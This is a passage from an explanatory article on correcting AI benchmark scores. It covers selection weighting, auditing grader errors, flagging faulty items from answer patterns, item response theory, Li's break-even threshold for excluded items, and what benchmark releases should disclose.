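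*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting money laundering, uses the weighting method on a large scale. From about a million simulated transactions, it includes all 1,251 illicit ones and 2,502 legitimate ones. The legitimate ones consist of every transaction that conventional detection software scored as especially suspicious and a sample of the rest, drawn at known rates.

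One third of the transactions in the smaller set are illicit, so a system that flags every transaction is right 33.3% of the time there, but it would be right only 0.123% of the time on the full set. Applying the weights to the smaller set recovers the 0.123% figure. With the weights applied, seven language models did little better than flagging everything, although between 31.6% and 34.1% of their flags in the smaller set were right.

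Nitarach and colleagues tested the design by using one type of detection software to choose transactions and then evaluating another type on them. They measured errors in the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of illicit transactions the system finds. The typical error was at most 2.58 points, compared with 4.44 to 7.41 when they sampled all legitimate transactions at the same rate. The 95% intervals averaged 27 to 55 points wide, so a single weighted score can still be very uncertain.

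### Auditing passes as well as failures

Grading errors carry over into a weighted score. Auditors can estimate these errors without favouring a model by checking random samples of both its passes and its failures.

In the earlier example, a model passed 800 of 1,000 coding tasks, but the tests misjudged 60 of the passes and 100 of the failures. If auditors check 100 random passes and 100 random failures, on average they find 7.5 incomplete solutions among the passes and 50 correct ones among the failures. The corrected number of successes is then 800 × 92.5% + 200 × 50% = 840, which matches the true success rate of 84%.

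Auditing every model this way is expensive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for reusing error rates from answers that people have already checked:

corrected score = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1),

where *p* is the reported score, *q*₁ is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and *q*₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Here, *q*₁ is 740/840, or 88.1%, and *q*₀ is 100/160, or 62.5%. Putting these into the formula with *p* = 80% gives 84% again. The formula works for another model only if the grader makes mistakes on its answers at the same rates. That may not hold if one model often finds unusual solutions that the tests reject.

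Sampling answers with both correct and wrong verdicts also guards against false signs of quality. Nitarach and colleagues ran simple word-based checks on 1,000 written answers. The checks passed 84.5% of the answers with a correct verdict but also 56.2% of those with a wrong one, so a sample of only correct answers might have overstated how well the checks identify sound work.

### Finding faults from patterns of answers

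Experts can't review every item in a large benchmark, but *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to decide which items to check first. Models that do well on most items should usually do well on any particular item, so if weak models pass an item and strong ones fail it, the answer key may be wrong.

Truong and colleagues looked for faulty items in nine benchmarks. For each item, they calculated how strongly success on it correlates with success on every other item, then averaged the results. Experts reviewed the 50 items with the lowest averages in each benchmark. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the 50 were faulty. For one question about a total price in dollars, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

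Land uses a similar signal, which is whether stronger models are more or less likely to agree with the answer key. Across 114 models and seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels. Of all the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. A language model made these judgements by combining several other models' assessments, so they are less reliable than expert review.

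These methods need varied results, so Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. The methods also assume that one general ability explains most of the scores, so a sound item that tests a separate skill can look faulty.

Benchmarks made of items that every panel model failed have a bigger problem. If all the models get the same result on an item, there is no pattern to examine. Land excluded 1,685 items for this reason, though the models got most of them right. Builders of an adversarially filtered test would need answers from other models, or would have to wait until newer models solve some of the items.

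Some benchmark builders also remove items that a model seems to have memorised. Chai, Yu and Sakuma warn in *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) that this changes the test and that imperfect detectors may introduce selection bias. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items have leaked, and a model solves all of them and 60% of the other 900, for a score of 64%. A detector removes 80 of the leaked items, but also 90 clean ones that the model solves easily. The model now solves 470 of the remaining 830 items, or 57%, which is about 3 points below its 60% score on clean items. Before filtering, its score was 4 points too high.

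### Estimating difficulty and ability together

Item response theory is a family of statistical models, originally developed for human exams, that estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test takers together. In a common version,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* describes how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. If *a* is 1, a model two units above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance.

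This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Suppose one model solves half of a set of items with difficulty 0, and another solves half of a set with difficulty 2. Their scores are equal, but their estimated abilities are 0 and 2.

The comparison depends on where the item difficulties come from. *Learning More from Less* (2026) uses the pass rate across all the models under evaluation, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits difficulties to the same group of models that it rates. This circularity can distort ratings. Suppose six of ten models share a base model and fail an item that the other four solve. With a pass rate of 40%, the item looks fairly hard, although it is easy for models that don't share that base. Such a model will seem exceptionally able on a test full of these items. The circularity matters less in these two works because both aim to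 shorten existing benchmarks.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) partially solves this by estimating question difficulties from earlier models' answers and holding them fixed when rating a new model. The new model's answers can't affect the difficulties used to rate it, but answers from related earlier models can. The estimates also become inaccurate if different questions are hard for new models.

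There may not be enough models to estimate the difficulties well. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI benchmarks often have many items and few models, while the human exams for which these methods were designed may have thousands of test takers. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), they found that 30 test takers are too few to recover the items' properties reliably. They recommend a check that any analyst can run, which is to simulate answers from the fitted statistical model, refit it to those answers, and see whether it recovers the values used in the simulation.

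Adversarial filtering makes this even harder. If every panel model failed an item, we know only that it was hard for those models, and the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. Analysts need results from models outside the panel, or extra assumptions, to estimate the item's difficulty.

### How different would the missing items have to be?

Sometimes the builders have already thrown away the easy items, or never collected them. Li's break-even threshold shows how different the missing items would have to be to reverse a comparison between two models:

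break-even change = lead on the kept items ÷ share of the pool excluded.

Suppose model A leads model B by 6 points on the 40% of the pool that builders kept. The models tie on the whole pool if A trails by 4 points on the excluded 60%, since 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. The threshold is therefore a 10-point drop in A's lead between the kept and excluded items (6 ÷ 0.6), and B comes out ahead on the whole pool only if the drop is larger than that.

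The threshold can't show whether such a change is likely. If more than half of the pool is excluded and nothing is known about those items, even a 100-point lead on the kept items can't establish which model scores higher on the full pool. Testing a random sample of the excluded items can help. If the models get different results on 30% of items, a sample of about 115 gives a margin of error of 10 points on the gap between them, so a 6-point lead for A in that sample would only just rule out a reversal.

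Li tested the formula on WN18RR, which uses the same word meanings as WN18, with some merged. Models must predict missing links between meanings, and their score is the average share of wrong candidates they rank below the right one. On the kept candidates, one model, DistMult, led another, ConvE, by 0.0057. On average, 63.37% of the candidates for each link were missing from the benchmark, so the threshold was 0.0057 ÷ 0.6337 = 0.0090. Li trained both models on the larger database and found an actual change of 0.0253, which put ConvE ahead by 0.0104 on the full set.

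This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models. It disappeared when Li reweighted the missing word meanings to match how common the kept ones were in the training data, so which model was better depended on the choice of target population. On another popular score, based on how high the right answer ranks, DistMult stayed ahead throughout. Li proves that this score has no break-even threshold when a benchmark removes candidates within each question.

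Li's free tool, ScopeCard, automates these checks for fixed selection rules. A user supplies the released benchmark, the original pool and the way the benchmark scores models. The tool then reports:

- whether the files support any claim about the original pool
- what share of the pool the benchmark excludes
- how large the break-even change is, if the chosen score has one
- whether the stated rule reproduces the released set

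The tool stops if fewer than half of the released entries appear in the supplied pool. It doesn't measure how models perform on the excluded entries, and so far only internal users have tested it. Li provides separate scripts for filters based on model results.

### What a benchmark release should disclose

Other researchers can apply most of these corrections if builders publish enough information. The first three items below draw on Li's recommendations, and the others follow from the problems described in earlier sections.

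- **Population:** the target population, the item pool, and how many items each step removed.
- **Rule:** the selection rule, including how it handles ties, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the released set.
- **Panel:** every panel model and its model line, its result on each item, and whether the published scores use those same answers. Builders should also report panel models and their relatives separately.
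- **Probabilities:** each kept item's chance of selection, with the weighted score beside the filtered one.
- **Human data:** when people did the tasks, what AI they could use, how many attempts failed, and who dropped out.
- **Audits:** the error rates in random samples of passes and failures.
- **Unpublished attempts:** how many selection rules and model versions the builders or developers tried.

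In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluation can't become a rigorous science without results for individual items. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a common format and a shared repository for these results, so analysts can combine them across benchmarks.

### What the remedies cost

Headroom in this table means the room that a test leaves for better models to score higher.

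| Remedy | Money | Headroom | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the target and rule first | Little | No loss | No loss |
| Use old human records | Little | Often low, because models may have seen the solutions | Usually already lost |
| Time people without AI | Can exceed a million dollars for 50 very long tasks | No loss | The people timed see the tasks |
| Use separate or larger panels | More model runs | Some loss if the voters are weaker than the scored models | More developers' systems receive the items |
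| Rerun the panel | One more run per panel model | A little, since scores rise | No further loss |
| Keep some easy items | 40% more runs in the example above | No loss if builders also report the hard items separately | No loss |
| Audit passes and failures | Expert time for every checked answer | Can fall, because some apparent failures were correct | Reviewers see the items |
| Analyse answer patterns or use item response theory | Runs of dozens of models | Can fall if builders remove faulty items | Many developers' systems receive the items |
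| Calculate the break-even threshold | Almost none | No loss | Requires the size of the pool, not its contents |

Running dozens of models can be expensive. Kawano and colleagues cite $9,337 to test a single model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, at 2022 prices. At that rate, testing 60 models would cost about $560,000. Keeping 80 easy items is much cheaper, although reviewers would also have to check them for faults.

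Secrecy matters because, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains, an item that circulates among test takers no longer measures what it did before. Builders can avoid much of this problem by publishing each item's code number, selection probability and results while keeping its text private. Outsiders could then calculate weighted scores and look for suspicious patterns, but they would need the text to check whether a flagged item was faulty.
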